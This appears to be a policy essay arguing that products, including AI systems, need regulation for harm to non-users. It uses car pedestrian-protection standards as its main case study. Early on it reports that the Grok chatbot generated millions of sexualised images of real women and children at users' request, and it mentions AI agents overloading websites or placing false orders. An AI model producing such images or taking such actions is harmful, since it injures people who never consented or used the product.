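# Regulating AI products for harms to bystanders rather than to their users

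## Who is a bystander, and why do markets neglect bystanders?

Product safety law mainly protects the people who buy and use products. A smaller part protects everyone else. For example, some rules make car fronts less dangerous to pedestrians, while others keep drones away from the people below them or stop one person's radio transmitter from interfering with another's signal. The economic case for such rules differs from the case for consumer protection, and it may extend to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems also harm people who do not use them.

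A pedestrian hit by a car at a crossing is a bystander. So is a woman whose photograph a stranger copies from a social network and feeds into an image generator, asking for a version without her clothes. Neither of them chose the product, read its terms or could have switched it off. The second case has become common. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

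### Users, deployers, developers and bystanders

The developer is the company that trains an AI model or builds the system that goes on sale. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the system to work and gives others access to it or subjects them to it. The user operates it, usually by giving it instructions. One company can be both developer and deployer, as xAI was when it built Grok and ran it on X. The vocabulary of the EU's AI Act is slightly different. It has "providers" where most writers have developers, and a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer under it, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?*

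A bystander, or non-user, is a person harmed by a product that they neither bought nor were using when the harm occurred. A driver who parks and crosses the road is therefore a bystander to the next car. Some of the women in the Grok images used X, but they were not using Grok when someone altered their pictures. People in other cars can also be bystanders. In the New York case *Codling v. Paglia*, which concerned a car with defective power steering, the people hurt were in another car, and the judge's instructions to the jury covered "innocent bystanders" who were not using the defective product.

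Some cases are harder to classify. A passenger in a friend's car did not buy it, but she is not a bystander, because she chose to get in and is using the car to travel. Carmakers also have a commercial reason to protect her, because buyers expect to carry friends and children.

A job applicant screened by an employer's AI system neither bought the system nor operates it, so she literally meets the definition of a bystander. But she is connected to the employer in ways that a pedestrian is not connected to a driver. She applied for the job, the employer is deliberately using the system on her, and discrimination law already limits what the employer may do with the result. The employer also has some reason to worry about errors, because a bad filter loses good candidates, though that reason is weak when good candidates are plentiful.

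The patient whose doctor consults an AI system is closer to the passenger. The doctor uses the tool on the patient's behalf, owes the patient care, and can lose the patient to another practice. The applicant and the patient are both borderline cases because the product affects them through a deployer who knows them, and they have some of a customer's leverage over that deployer, so a rule that suits pedestrians may not suit them.

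A user's family members can be users or bystanders. A husband who talks to his wife's AI companion is also a user. If he never uses it, it may still harm him. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) describes harm to third parties that arises when long emotional exchanges with a system change what its user expects of other people. A husband harmed in this way is a bystander in the strict sense, though the harm reaches him through his wife's conduct and would be hard to trace to the product.

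The owner of a website that an AI agent visits is also a strict bystander. (An AI agent is a system that acts in software or in the world over many steps with little supervision.) The owner neither bought the agent nor gave it the task, but the agent may overload the owner's server or place a false order. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat effects on people who were not party to the delegation as an "externality of action". Unlike a pedestrian, the owner can try to block automated visitors, at least recognisable ones. An owner who has signed a contract to admit the agent is a business partner and no longer a bystander.

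Any count of victims depends on where one draws these lines. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 reported incidents by whether the victim had interacted with the system "directly and intentionally", and found that most victims had not. Under that test, an applicant who answers an interview bot's questions counts as interacting, although she bought nothing. An earlier review of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in how generative and traditional AI cause harm. In a third dataset, from *AI Harmonics* (2025), users and "vulnerable groups" bear the most harms, but vulnerable groups can include both users and bystanders.

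The subject excludes harms that come from making and running AI rather than from using the product. For example, noise from a data centre harms its neighbours, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists data centres' effects on access to affordable, clean water among the external costs of AI. Planning and environmental law can deal with these harms at the site, whatever the model is for. The subject also excludes the harm to an illustrator when a developer scrapes her pictures for training, but it includes the harm when a user impersonates her with the finished system.

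### The externality argument

An externality is a cost of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. Suppose a product sells for 1,000, and one unit in a thousand injures a bystander over its life. If the injury is valued at 100,000, each unit causes bystanders an expected 100 in injury. A design change that costs the maker 30 per unit would reduce this to 20, saving bystanders 80 but saving the buyer nothing. Similarly, a car bonnet that is gentler on a pedestrian's head does little for the driver. The US road-safety regulator proposed a standard for this kind of head protection in the Federal Register (2024).

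A maker who adopts the change must charge 1,030 or give up 30 of profit. Both versions are equally good for the buyer, who takes the cheaper one. The maker foresees this and leaves the change out. The change would have saved society 80 at a cost of 30, so society loses 50 on every unit sold, or 50 million on a million units. Nobody in the example is malicious or badly informed. Even a buyer who knew the exact injury figures would save 30 by choosing the cheaper version, so a warning label does not help.

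If the same change instead protects the buyer, it spares the buyer 80 in expected injury for a price increase of 30. The buyer comes out 50 ahead, and makers who offer the change win customers. The market can still fail if the buyer undervalues the change. A buyer who believes it is worth only 20 will decline it, but better information may be enough to fix that.

Many real features protect both buyers and bystanders, and whether buyers will pay for them depends on how the benefit is split. Suppose a feature costs $30 and provides $80 of benefit in total. If $35 of the benefit goes to the buyer, the buyer will pay for the feature, and bystanders will get the other $45 for free. If only $25 goes to the buyer, the buyer won't pay for it, although its total value is the same. Automatic emergency braking protects both groups because it prevents collisions with other cars as well as with pedestrians.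 The invented cost of $30 looks realistic, since GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports the regulator's estimate that the US braking rule costs about $23 per light vehicle.

The price is also too low because it leaves out the harm to bystanders. Without the design change, a buyer who values the product at 1,060 buys it for 1,000 and gains 60, while bystanders lose an expected 100. Society would be 40 better off without that sale. The market therefore supplies too much of a product that is too dangerous.

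Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, made both points about people they call "strangers". A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison customers, but probably not if its delivery vehicles hit pedestrians. They are otherwise sceptical of lawsuits over widely sold products, because market pressure and regulation already protect customers and litigation is expensive. They find a stronger case for liability when strangers are harmed, because the market pressure is missing. Most of their examples involve a firm's own vans, tankers and cranes. When a firm sells a product, someone else operates it and may owe the victim money, which matters for one of the objections below.

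### Objections

Makers' concern for their reputations may not lead them to protect bystanders. Polinsky and Shavell cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill: Exxon's revenue was $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill and $23.6 billion in the next. This is weak evidence, because quarterly revenue moves with the price of oil. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) provide a better test in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They took 40 cases in which British authorities announced a penalty against a listed company, measured the change in its share price over three days, and subtracted the fine and any compensation to estimate the reputational loss. The estimated loss was 2.31% of firm value when firms had wronged customers or investors, but when they had wronged third parties the estimate was a gain of 0.43%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lighter fines do not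 explain the gap, because fines were on average slightly heavier in the third-party cases. However, there were only 14 third-party cases, and they involved offenses with no identifiable victim, such as lax controls on money laundering.

The Grok scandal had many identifiable victims, yet Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). An analyst in the article credited promotion on X, so the figures show only that the scandal did not drive users away in large numbers, not that it attracted them. X restricted the image tool in January, amid a public outcry and government investigations in several countries.

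A broader version of the objection holds that harm to others always ends up costing the company money, through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Allmendinger and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with the filings in which US-listed companies must tell investors about risks that matter financially. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after. Filings covered 67% of system failures but 2% of harms such as disinformation, which fall on the public at large and seldom give any one person a legal claim. Filings are an indirect measure, since a company may bear a cost without mentioning it, and the undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Overall, reputation weakens the externality argument most where buyers can learn about their own risk from harm to bystanders, as with a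 car that fails to detect pedestrians and may also fail to detect a lorry.

Some buyers will pay to protect strangers. In the example, a buyer will pay the 30 if they weigh a stranger's loss at least three eighths as heavily as their own (30 divided by 80). If a fifth of buyers feel that way and can tell which version is safer for others, a maker may offer them the safer version, but the other four fifths of units will stay as they were. Conscience doesn't help when people buy a product to do harm. Someone who wants a nude picture of a stranger, for example, will not pay extra for a generator that refuses to make one. Li and colleagues recorded malicious use in 198 of their incidents.

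Insurance can protect bystanders better than buyers' consciences can. If drivers must compensate the pedestrians they injure, and must insure against it, the insurer bears the 80 and can charge less for the safer car. The buyer then pays for the design change to get the lower premium. Hay and Spier reach a similar result for buyers who must themselves pay for harm to others, though it fails when the buyers lack the money. Insurance has this effect only if the law makes someone liable and premiums depend on the product's design. Even for cars, it has worked only partly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, tests how well cars brake for pedestrians. Streetsblog USA reported in *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) that 11% of the systems the institute tested on 2023 models avoided the dummy in every condition.

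Finally, the parties could bargain, an idea economists associate with Ronald Coase. Bystanders stand to gain 80 from the change, so they could offer the maker 40 to make it, and both sides would profit. This is plausible when the parties are few and know each other, as when a large website negotiates with the developer of an agent. It would not work for pedestrians. If 10,000 people cross a car's path during its life, each gains less than 0.01 from the change, none of them knows in advance which car will matter, and each would rather let the others pay. The woman in the photograph could not bargain in advance either, because she doesn't know there is anything to bargain over until the picture exists.

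### Three instruments

A performance standard sets a test and a limit that the product must meet, and leaves the design to the maker. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finalised a braking rule in 2024 that required new cars from 2029 to stop without touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Makers could choose the sensors. A standard directly solves the problem in the earlier example, because every maker has to spend the 30 and none can undercut the others by leaving the change out. But someone has to be able to write the test and show that passing it means fewer injuries.

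Regulators can enforce the same product standard before or after sale. Under type approval, nobody may sell a model until an authority has examined a sample and granted permission. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the standard and starts selling, and the authority checks only afterwards, with recalls and penalties if the declaration was false. Type approval can catch a dangerous design before it injures anyone, but it also delays safe ones. Self-certification avoids that delay, but bystanders bear the risk of a maker's mistake until the authority finds it.

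Liability makes the maker pay after harm occurs. Under negligence, the maker pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court would expect it to make a design change that costs 30 and prevents 80 of injury, so the maker does, and victims bear the remaining 20. Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm however careful it was. It makes the same change, but it also pays the remaining 20 and adds that to the price, which discourages purchases that are worth less than the harm they do. Product liability, which covers makers and sellers for harm caused by product defects, falls between the two, depending on how readily courts find a defect. It developed around harm to customers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* of 1965, an influential summary of American law, made sellers strictly liable to users and consumers. In the passage reproduced by Open Textbooks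 for Hong Kong, it expressed no opinion on whether "casual bystanders" could recover too.

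## How do vehicle rules protect people outside the car?

Since 2005, Europe and Japan have required car fronts to meet performance standards meant to protect pedestrians, and researchers have compared the test results with injuries in real crashes. The United States has proposed a similar standard but has no such rule in force today.

In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died in US traffic crashes and more than 71,000 were injured, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*. Between 2001 and 2021, annual deaths among people inside passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose from 4,901 to 7,388, as NHTSA (2024) noted when it added pedestrian tests to its consumer ratings. The externality argument implies a gap like this, but the figures are only suggestive, since road design, speed and the number of people walking also affect pedestrian deaths.

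### The headform test

When a car hits someone crossing the road, the bumper usually strikes the side of the leg first. The front edge of the bonnet then hits the thigh or pelvis, and the upper body swings down until the head hits the car. The headform test reproduces only the head impact. A launcher fires an artificial head at the bonnet of a stationary car, and instruments inside the head record how abruptly it stops.

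Two international documents, both administered by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), set out the test. Global Technical Regulation No. 9 (2008) is a template that governments can write into their own law. UN Regulation No. 127 binds the countries that apply it, and its original text is in UNECE's *Proposal for a Regulation on Pedestrian Safety* (2010). The American version, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024), adapts the global regulation's head tests and explains the reasoning behind them.

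In the test, two headforms hit the bonnet at 35 km/h. Both are aluminium spheres 165 mm across with a synthetic skin. One weighs 3.5 kg and represents the head of a six-year-old child, and the other weighs 4.5 kg and represents the head of an average-sized man. The child's head comes down at 50 degrees below the horizontal and the adult's at 65 degrees, because a taller person's head swings down more steeply. Researchers derived these numbers from experiments with cadavers and dummies, computer models and reconstructions of real collisions. Together they represent a car hitting a pedestrian at 40 km/h (25 mph). About 70% of the collisions that injure pedestrians happen at or below that speed.

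NHTSA prefers to fire a dummy head at a parked car rather than drive the car into a complete dummy. Results with a complete dummy are hard to repeat because a small change in how it stands changes where its head lands. A complete dummy also has only one height, so its head would never reach the parts of the bonnet that shorter or taller people hit.

The test area depends on a measurement called the wrap-around distance. Testers hold one end of a tape on the ground directly below the front of the bumper, then pull it taut up the front of the car and over the bonnet. A point's wrap-around distance is the length of tape needed to reach it. In a 40 km/h crash, a pedestrian's head hits the car at a wrap-around distance roughly equal to the pedestrian's height, so near 1,700 mm for someone 1.7 m tall. The measurement includes both the height and the length of the front, so the same procedure works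 on a low saloon and a tall pickup.

The child headform test covers the bonnet between 1,000 mm and 1,700 mm, or from the front edge of the bonnet if that lies further back. The adult headform test covers 1,700 mm to 2,100 mm, or to the rear of the bonnet if that comes sooner. An 82.5 mm strip along the edges of the bonnet, half the headform's diameter, is exempt.

Each impact produces a score on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), where higher is worse. Under Regulation 127, the score may not exceed 1,000 over two thirds of the combined child and adult area, or 1,700 anywhere else. To protect children, at least half of the child area must also meet the limit of 1,000. For example, if a car has a child area of 0.9 square metres and an adult area of 0.6, two thirds of the total is 1.0 square metre. If the whole adult area scores below 1,000, the two-thirds rule requires only another 0.4 square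 metres from the child area, but the children's rule raises this to 0.45.

The looser limit of 1,700 exists because cars need hinges, locks and engine parts, and bonnets need stiff edges so that they do not flutter at speed. The maker chooses which parts of the area this limit applies to.

Small differences in wording change how strict the rule is. Regulation 127 applies the two-thirds share to the area that remains after subtracting the exempt edges. NHTSA would apply it to the whole bonnet area, but the soft part would still have to lie inside the edges. If the bonnet area is 1.8 square metres and the edges take up 0.3, Regulation 127 requires 1.0 square metre below 1,000. NHTSA's version would require 1.2, which is 80% of the 1.5 square metres that testers can hit.

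### The Head Injury Criterion

The formula for the score is:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

The integral runs from t₁ to t₂, two moments during the impact, measured in seconds. The acceleration a is in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). The square bracket is the average acceleration between the two moments. The formula raises that average to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the length of the interval. The score is the highest value for any interval of up to 15 milliseconds.

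If a head decelerates at a constant 100 g for 10 milliseconds, the average is 100, and 100 to the power of 2.5 is 100,000. Multiplying by 0.010 seconds gives 1,000. No other interval gives a higher result. An interval of 5 milliseconds gives 500, and one of 15 milliseconds gives about 544 because it includes 5 milliseconds without deceleration.

The exponent makes the score higher for sudden stops. If the same head stops in half the time, at 200 g for 5 milliseconds, it loses the same amount of speed, but the score rises to 2,828.

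This example is close to the real test because a deceleration of 100 g for 10 milliseconds removes 35.3 km/h, almost exactly the speed of the headform. The head travels about 4.9 cm while it stops. Stopping it with a score of 1,700 would take about 3.4 cm. Real bonnets do not slow a head at a steady rate, so they generally need more room. Carmakers can provide it by leaving a gap between the bonnet and the engine, or by designing hinges and headlight frames to collapse. A very soft bonnet can fail as badly as a stiff one, because the head goes through to the engine. Some cars have an "active" bonnet, which pops up when a sensor detects that the car has hit someone.

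NHTSA estimates that the risk of a severe or worse brain injury (at least 4 on a six-point medical scale) is 11% at the HIC limit of 1,000 and 36% at the limit of 1,700. A car could therefore pass and still expose pedestrians to substantial danger. If heads landed evenly across the test area of a car that only just passed, the average risk would be about 19%.

HIC measures only straight-line acceleration, but rotation of the head can also cause concussion. NHTSA considered measuring rotation and decided against it for now, partly because a test head without a neck or body may not rotate realistically.

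Speed is a bigger limitation. Half of American pedestrian deaths occur at vehicle speeds above about 70 km/h. In crashes well above 40 km/h, the body tends to slide along the bonnet and the head lands beyond it. Raising the test speed would therefore make the test less realistic. It would also soon make the test very hard to pass, because a headform at 61 km/h carries three times as much energy as one at 35 km/h. Automatic braking may help by slowing a fast car to a speed at which a soft bonnet makes a difference.

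Another gap concerns active bonnets, which rise to cushion a pedestrian's head. Under Regulation 127, testers fire the headform with the protective device already activated or ready to work, so the impact test measures how soft the raised bonnet is but not whether the sensor detects a child. The manufacturer has to show that the device will respond properly to a real pedestrian.

### Do better scores mean fewer injuries?

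The best evidence comes from Sweden, where a national database combines police reports with hospital records. *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP* (Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues, 2011) used this database to study 488 pedestrians hit by the fronts of cars between 2003 and 2010, on roads with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. Euro NCAP, a consumer programme, has rated new cars in Europe since 1997. Its pedestrian score, out of 36 points, combined headform tests with tests of the upper and lower leg. Cars with up to 9 points got one star, and cars with 10 to 18 got two.

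The researchers used each victim's injuries to estimate the risk of death or permanent impairment. They made separate estimates for three levels of impairment, measured on a Swedish insurance scale that rates the loss of a foot at 9%.

| Outcome | Hit by a one-star car | Hit by a two-star car | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or at least 1% impairment | 48.6% | 40.5% | −17% |
| Death or at least 5% impairment | 27.1% | 20.0% | −26% |
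| Death or at least 10% impairment | 14.8% | 9.2% | −38% |

All three differences were statistically significant, but they could be due to confounding. People who buy two-star cars might drive more carefully, for example, or the cars might be newer and have better brakes. Strandroth and colleagues found no important differences in the age of the cars, the characteristics of drivers and victims, or road and light conditions. They also looked at 73 crashes on faster roads, where one-star and two-star cars did about equally badly. This supports design as the cause, because a softer front should help mainly at low speeds, while careful driving should help on faster roads too. With only 73 crashes, however, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

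Strandroth and colleagues suggest that the scores in the early years owed more to coincidence than to engineering aimed at pedestrians. This makes the comparison more credible, since the safer cars were not simply the products of more safety-conscious firms. But the study could not show whether scores still predict injuries once carmakers start designing for the test, because only 13 of its 488 pedestrians had been hit by three-star cars.

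A larger follow-up study, *Correlation between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* (Strandroth, Sternlund and colleagues, 2014), compared cars with low, medium and high scores using about 1,200 injured pedestrians and 2,000 injured cyclists. Pedestrian injuries were 20% to 56% lower with high-scoring cars than with low-scoring ones, depending on the measure. Head injuries leading to permanent impairment fell the most, by 80% to 90%. Cyclists also benefited, but only in the comparison of medium-scoring with high-scoring cars. The reduction was not statistically significant for pedestrians whose worst injury was serious or worse, a category that includes most life-threatening injuries.

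American data are much more limited. Mueller, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Relationship between Pedestrian Headform Tests and Injury and Fatality Rates*, tested seven small cars from the model years 2002 to 2007 and compared the results with injury and death rates among pedestrians struck by those cars in 14 states. Deaths ranged from 2.17 to 4.04 per 100 pedestrians struck across the seven cars. Cars with better Euro NCAP-style head scores had lower injury rates, with correlations of about −0.6. None of these correlations was statistically significant, which is unsurprising because with only seven cars a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in size to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

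Strandroth and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of police data from Britain, France and Germany that found no relationship between a car's pedestrian star rating and the severity of injuries. They suspect that the police categories were too coarse to show a difference. This is plausible because their own largest effects were on lasting impairment, which police officers cannot judge at the roadside. Still, there is good evidence overall that better-scoring cars injure pedestrians less severely at urban speeds, though there is much less evidence about deaths.

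### Tall and heavy vehicles

The headform test measures how hard a bonnet is, but the height of a car's front also matters for pedestrian safety. NHTSA reports that large SUVs and pickups from the mid-2000s did about as well as smaller vehicles in headform tests. Two big pickups, a 2003 Dodge Ram and a 2005 Chevrolet Silverado, stayed within the proposed limits at every point tested.

Light trucks, which include pickups, SUVs and vans, are deadlier than cars when they hit a pedestrian. In NHTSA's figures for frontal collisions in 2020, passenger cars injured 23,158 pedestrians and killed 1,972, while light trucks injured 15,803 and killed 1,969. That is 8.5 deaths per 100 injuries for cars and 12.5 for light trucks, which is 46% higher. This comparison is crude, because light trucks may be more common on fast rural roads.

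Studies that adjust for such differences find a similar pattern. *The Association between Passenger-Vehicle Front-End Profiles and Pedestrian Injury Severity in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024) analysed 17,897 American crashes. Vehicles with a front edge more than 40 inches (102 cm) high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with a sloping front no more than 30 inches (76 cm) high.

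In *The Effect of Front-End Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, Justin Tyndall (2024) matched American crash records with vehicle dimensions and estimated that an extra 10 cm of front-end height raises a pedestrian's risk of death by 22%. In *Injury Prevention*, Robinson and colleagues (2025) pooled 24 studies and found that pedestrians and cyclists hit by an SUV or light truck had 44% higher odds of death than those hit by a car. For children, the odds were 82% higher.

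These studies share a weakness because they rely on records of past crashes, few of which include the speed at impact. If drivers of tall vehicles hit people at higher speeds on the same kinds of road, some of the difference is due to speed. But there is also a clear physical explanation. A low front hits an adult's legs and tips the body onto the bonnet, while a tall one hits the pelvis or chest directly and can push the person to the ground. The grille may be the first thing to hit a small child's head.

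A car's weight matters a great deal to people in another car but probably much less to a pedestrian. If a 1,200 kg car hits a 75 kg person and the two move off together, the person reaches 94% of the car's original speed. Roughly doubling the car's weight to 2,500 kg raises that figure only to 97%, so the blow is little different.

The headform rule does little about the height of vehicle fronts. On vehicles with very tall fronts, the test area starts at the 1,000 mm line, so the test doesn't cover the grille below it. NHTSA has asked for comments on extending the area to the grille of large vehicles, where the heads of children and shorter adults may strike. Tyndall estimated that limiting front-end height to 1.25 m would prevent 509 American pedestrian deaths a year, more than seven times NHTSA's estimate for its head protection standard. The two estimates are not equally reliable, and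 a height limit would force makers to redesign some of their most popular models, but the estimates suggest that the rule leaves out the larger part of the problem, which would cost more to fix. Meanwhile, light trucks' share of US light vehicle sales grew from 52% in 2011 to 77% in 2020.

### How the rules came about

European governments set up a working group on pedestrian test methods in 1987. Euro NCAP began using similar methods in 1997, before any law required them. In 2001 the European manufacturers' association offered a voluntary commitment on pedestrian protection as an alternative to legislation (European Commission, 2007). Binding rules took effect in Europe and Japan in 2005.

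The rules have since become stricter and broader. In 2022 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted amendments that aligned Regulation 127 with the EU's revised safety law, according to *UN R127* (2022), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks car regulation. From 7 January 2026, the EU requirements also cover vehicles made in small series, according to a later entry on the site.

The United States began work on pedestrian protection rules early but did not finish them. In 1981 NHTSA proposed limiting how hard a bumper could hit a pedestrian's leg, then dropped the proposal because softer bumpers proved impractical. In 1991 it planned a rule on head impacts. Manufacturers replied that they would need major redesigns, and NHTSA, also unsure about the benefits, abandoned the plan. It later helped write the global regulation of 2008, but did not propose adopting the head tests in the United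 States until September 2024, as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 228.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would prevent 67.4 deaths a year, about 1% of the national total, though many of the people saved would still be injured. It would cost $2.86 to $3.50 per passenger car and $3.29 to $4.08 per light truck, for a total of $49 million to $60 million a year. NHTSA valued the benefits at roughly eleven times the cost. If these numbers are even approximately right, the American market has failed to supply a very cheap protection for bystanders.

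The costs are low partly because foreign rules already protect many American pedestrians. Carmakers sell the same basic designs around the world, so most passenger vehicles built on international platforms have the necessary head protection. The main exceptions are pickups and large SUVs designed for the American market, which made up about 22% of sales in 2020. A strict rule in one large market can therefore protect bystanders elsewhere, but only when carmakers find it cheaper to sell one design everywhere.

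The proposal appears to have stalled. NHTSA extended the comment period after September 2024. The law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that automated vehicles dominated the agenda the department published in July 2026, and that most other work became a lower priority. Its overview of the major pending rules does not mention head protection. Even if NHTSA issued a final rule now, manufacturers would have at least two years to comply.

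The automatic braking rule of 2024, FMVSS No. 127, got further but was challenged in court. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the Transportation Department reviews the rule, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, and the public has 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register.

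NHTSA's reason for the delay is that the technology has improved more slowly than it expected. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, braking systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light. The agency also wants evidence on false alarms, since a car that brakes for no reason may cause a crash behind it. Protecting pedestrians can therefore put other road users at risk. But many pedestrian deaths happen at night, so delaying the rule to let makers improve performance in the dark also leaves pedestrians longer without the protection they need most.

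### Why ratings are not enough

A regulator could instead publish test results and let buyers choose. The United States has begun to do this for pedestrian protection, under a programme that NHTSA adopted in 2024. Manufacturers submit their own test data and the agency checks a selection of vehicles. Models are scored out of 36 points, half for head protection and half for leg protection, and need at least 60% to pass. The headform tests are harder than those in the proposed standard, with an impact speed of 40 km/h and a test area that includes the windscreen. A test location earns full marks only if the HIC is below 650, and no marks at 1,700.

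NHTSA (2025) postponed the start by one model year. NHTSA published the first results on 18 September 2026. *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from ten manufacturers met the criteria. This count is hard to interpret as a success rate because manufacturers do not have to submit results. The website shows whether a model has passed, failed, is awaiting a rating or was never submitted.

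A car can also pass with a low score for head protection. With perfect scores for both parts of the leg, it would have 18 points and need only 3.6 more, a fifth of the available head points, to reach the threshold of 21.6. The proposed standard would not allow this trade-off, because every vehicle would have to meet the limits for the head.

NHTSA says that ratings can supplement a mandatory standard but cannot replace it. It cites two earlier technologies, rear-view cameras and electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid. When these were part of the ratings programme but not required, only about 70% of vehicles had them.

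The 70% figure may be optimistic for pedestrian protection. Buyers have much less reason to pay for a softer bonnet than for stability control, which protects them from crashing, or a rear-view camera, which makes parking easier and may save their own child.

The evidence from Europe is more favourable to ratings. Euro NCAP originally published pedestrian stars separately, so a car could earn a high rating for protecting its occupants even if it protected pedestrians poorly. In 2009 it made the pedestrian score part of the overall rating, so a maker that wanted five stars could no longer ignore pedestrians. The average pedestrian score rose from 16.8 points in 2009 to 19.1 in 2010. Binding rules were already in force by then, so the change in ratings may not explain the whole increase. Still, combining the scores makes sense if buyers care about the overall rating, because it can get them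 to pay for the safety of strangers.

Voluntary commitments have also had mixed results. In 2016, 20 carmakers covering more than 99% of the US market agreed to make automatic braking standard, and most met the 2022 target for lighter vehicles. The agreement covered collisions with other vehicles but not with pedestrians. Even so, NHTSA's head protection proposal cites agency data showing that about 87% of vehicles now produced have some form of pedestrian braking. The two functions can share sensors and software, so adding one costs little once a maker has installed the other. But the test results behind the proposed delay show that having the pedestrian function doesn't guarantee it works well.

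### Accepting each other's standards

Countries that apply Regulation 127 accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in Japan can be sold in Germany without another test. The United States is outside this system, and American carmakers certify their own vehicles. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the United States said they intended to "accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars.

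For most safety features, the question would be whether the American and European tests give similar protection, but the United States has no such test for bonnets. If the EU accepted American standards, a pickup could enter the European market without having passed a headform test. The buyer would know what kind of vehicle it was, but pedestrians would lose a protection that European law has given them since 2005. American acceptance of European standards would not cause this harm, because cars built for Europe already meet the stricter rule.

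The statement contained no timetable or list of standards, and it has had little visible effect on American rulemaking. Sidley's overview of the July 2026 agenda covers automated vehicles, braking and fuel economy, but no rule to recognise European standards. One solution would be for the EU to exclude pedestrian protection from any deal. Another would be for NHTSA to finish FMVSS No. 228, which would give the two sides similar head tests, though the United States would still have no binding equivalent of the European leg tests.

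### What made the rule possible

Regulators could write the headform rule because they understood how the injury happens. A head hits a hard surface and stops too quickly, and giving it more room to stop reduces the damage. This mechanism does not vary between countries or change with new car models, so a test designed in the 1990s can still be useful for a car designed today, although changes in the shape of vehicles have made it less complete.

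Different laboratories can repeat the headform test because its rules fix the headform's mass, speed and angle within narrow tolerances and use the wrap-around distance to determine where it should land. This precision also matters legally, because American safety standards must be objective and a manufacturer can challenge a failure. But because the test is so specific, it covers one kind of collision and ignores much of what happens in others.

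Governments could base the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) limit of 1,000 on evidence because researchers had linked HIC scores to the risk of brain injury. That link let governments estimate how many lives the limit would save, decide how much risk to accept, and compare the benefits of a lower limit with the cost of redesigning bonnets.

Finally, crash records made it possible to check whether the test worked, which took longer than any other step. The first Swedish results appeared 14 years after Euro NCAP began testing and six years after the European rules took effect, and they depended on hospital records detailed enough to distinguish a broken leg from a lasting disability. Governments had to act on the biomechanical evidence first, then wait until the new cars had hit enough people to show whether that decision was right.

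## How do other product rules limit harm to non-users?

The headform test for car bonnets works because researchers understand how a bonnet injures a head. Regulators of other products often know less about the harm, or cannot reproduce it in a laboratory, so they use other kinds of limit. Some rules cap a physical dose, such as the energy of an impact, and others cap the probability of harm. A rule can also prohibit a harmful effect or require the maker to take precautions.

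### Physical doses: drones and pesticides

Part 107 of the US aviation rules sets out when small drones may fly over people and divides the drones into four categories. A Category 1 drone weighs no more than 0.55 lb (250 g), including anything attached to it, and has no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. A Category 2 drone can be heavier, but if it hits someone, the injury must be less severe than the injury a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy.

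For Category 3 the figure rises to 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), but flight restrictions partly offset the increase. The drone may not fly over open-air gatherings. Elsewhere it may pass over people but not linger, unless they are taking part in the operation, under cover, or on a closed site and aware that drones may fly there. Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate.

A rigid 1 kg drone would reach 15 joules after falling only 1.5 m. But the rule limits the injury, not the drone's energy, so a maker can still comply by using a frame that crumples or a parachute that slows the fall.

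In Categories 2 and 3, the drone's maker must prove compliance by test, analysis or inspection. Nobody may fly the drone over people in those categories until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted both the method of proof and the maker's declaration that the drone passes. The FAA can also inspect the factory, watch tests and later withdraw its acceptance. This is stricter than the self-certification of American cars, although the FAA does not have to test the drone itself. Category 1 requires no declaration, so the pilot must check that the drone is light enough and has no dangerous blades.

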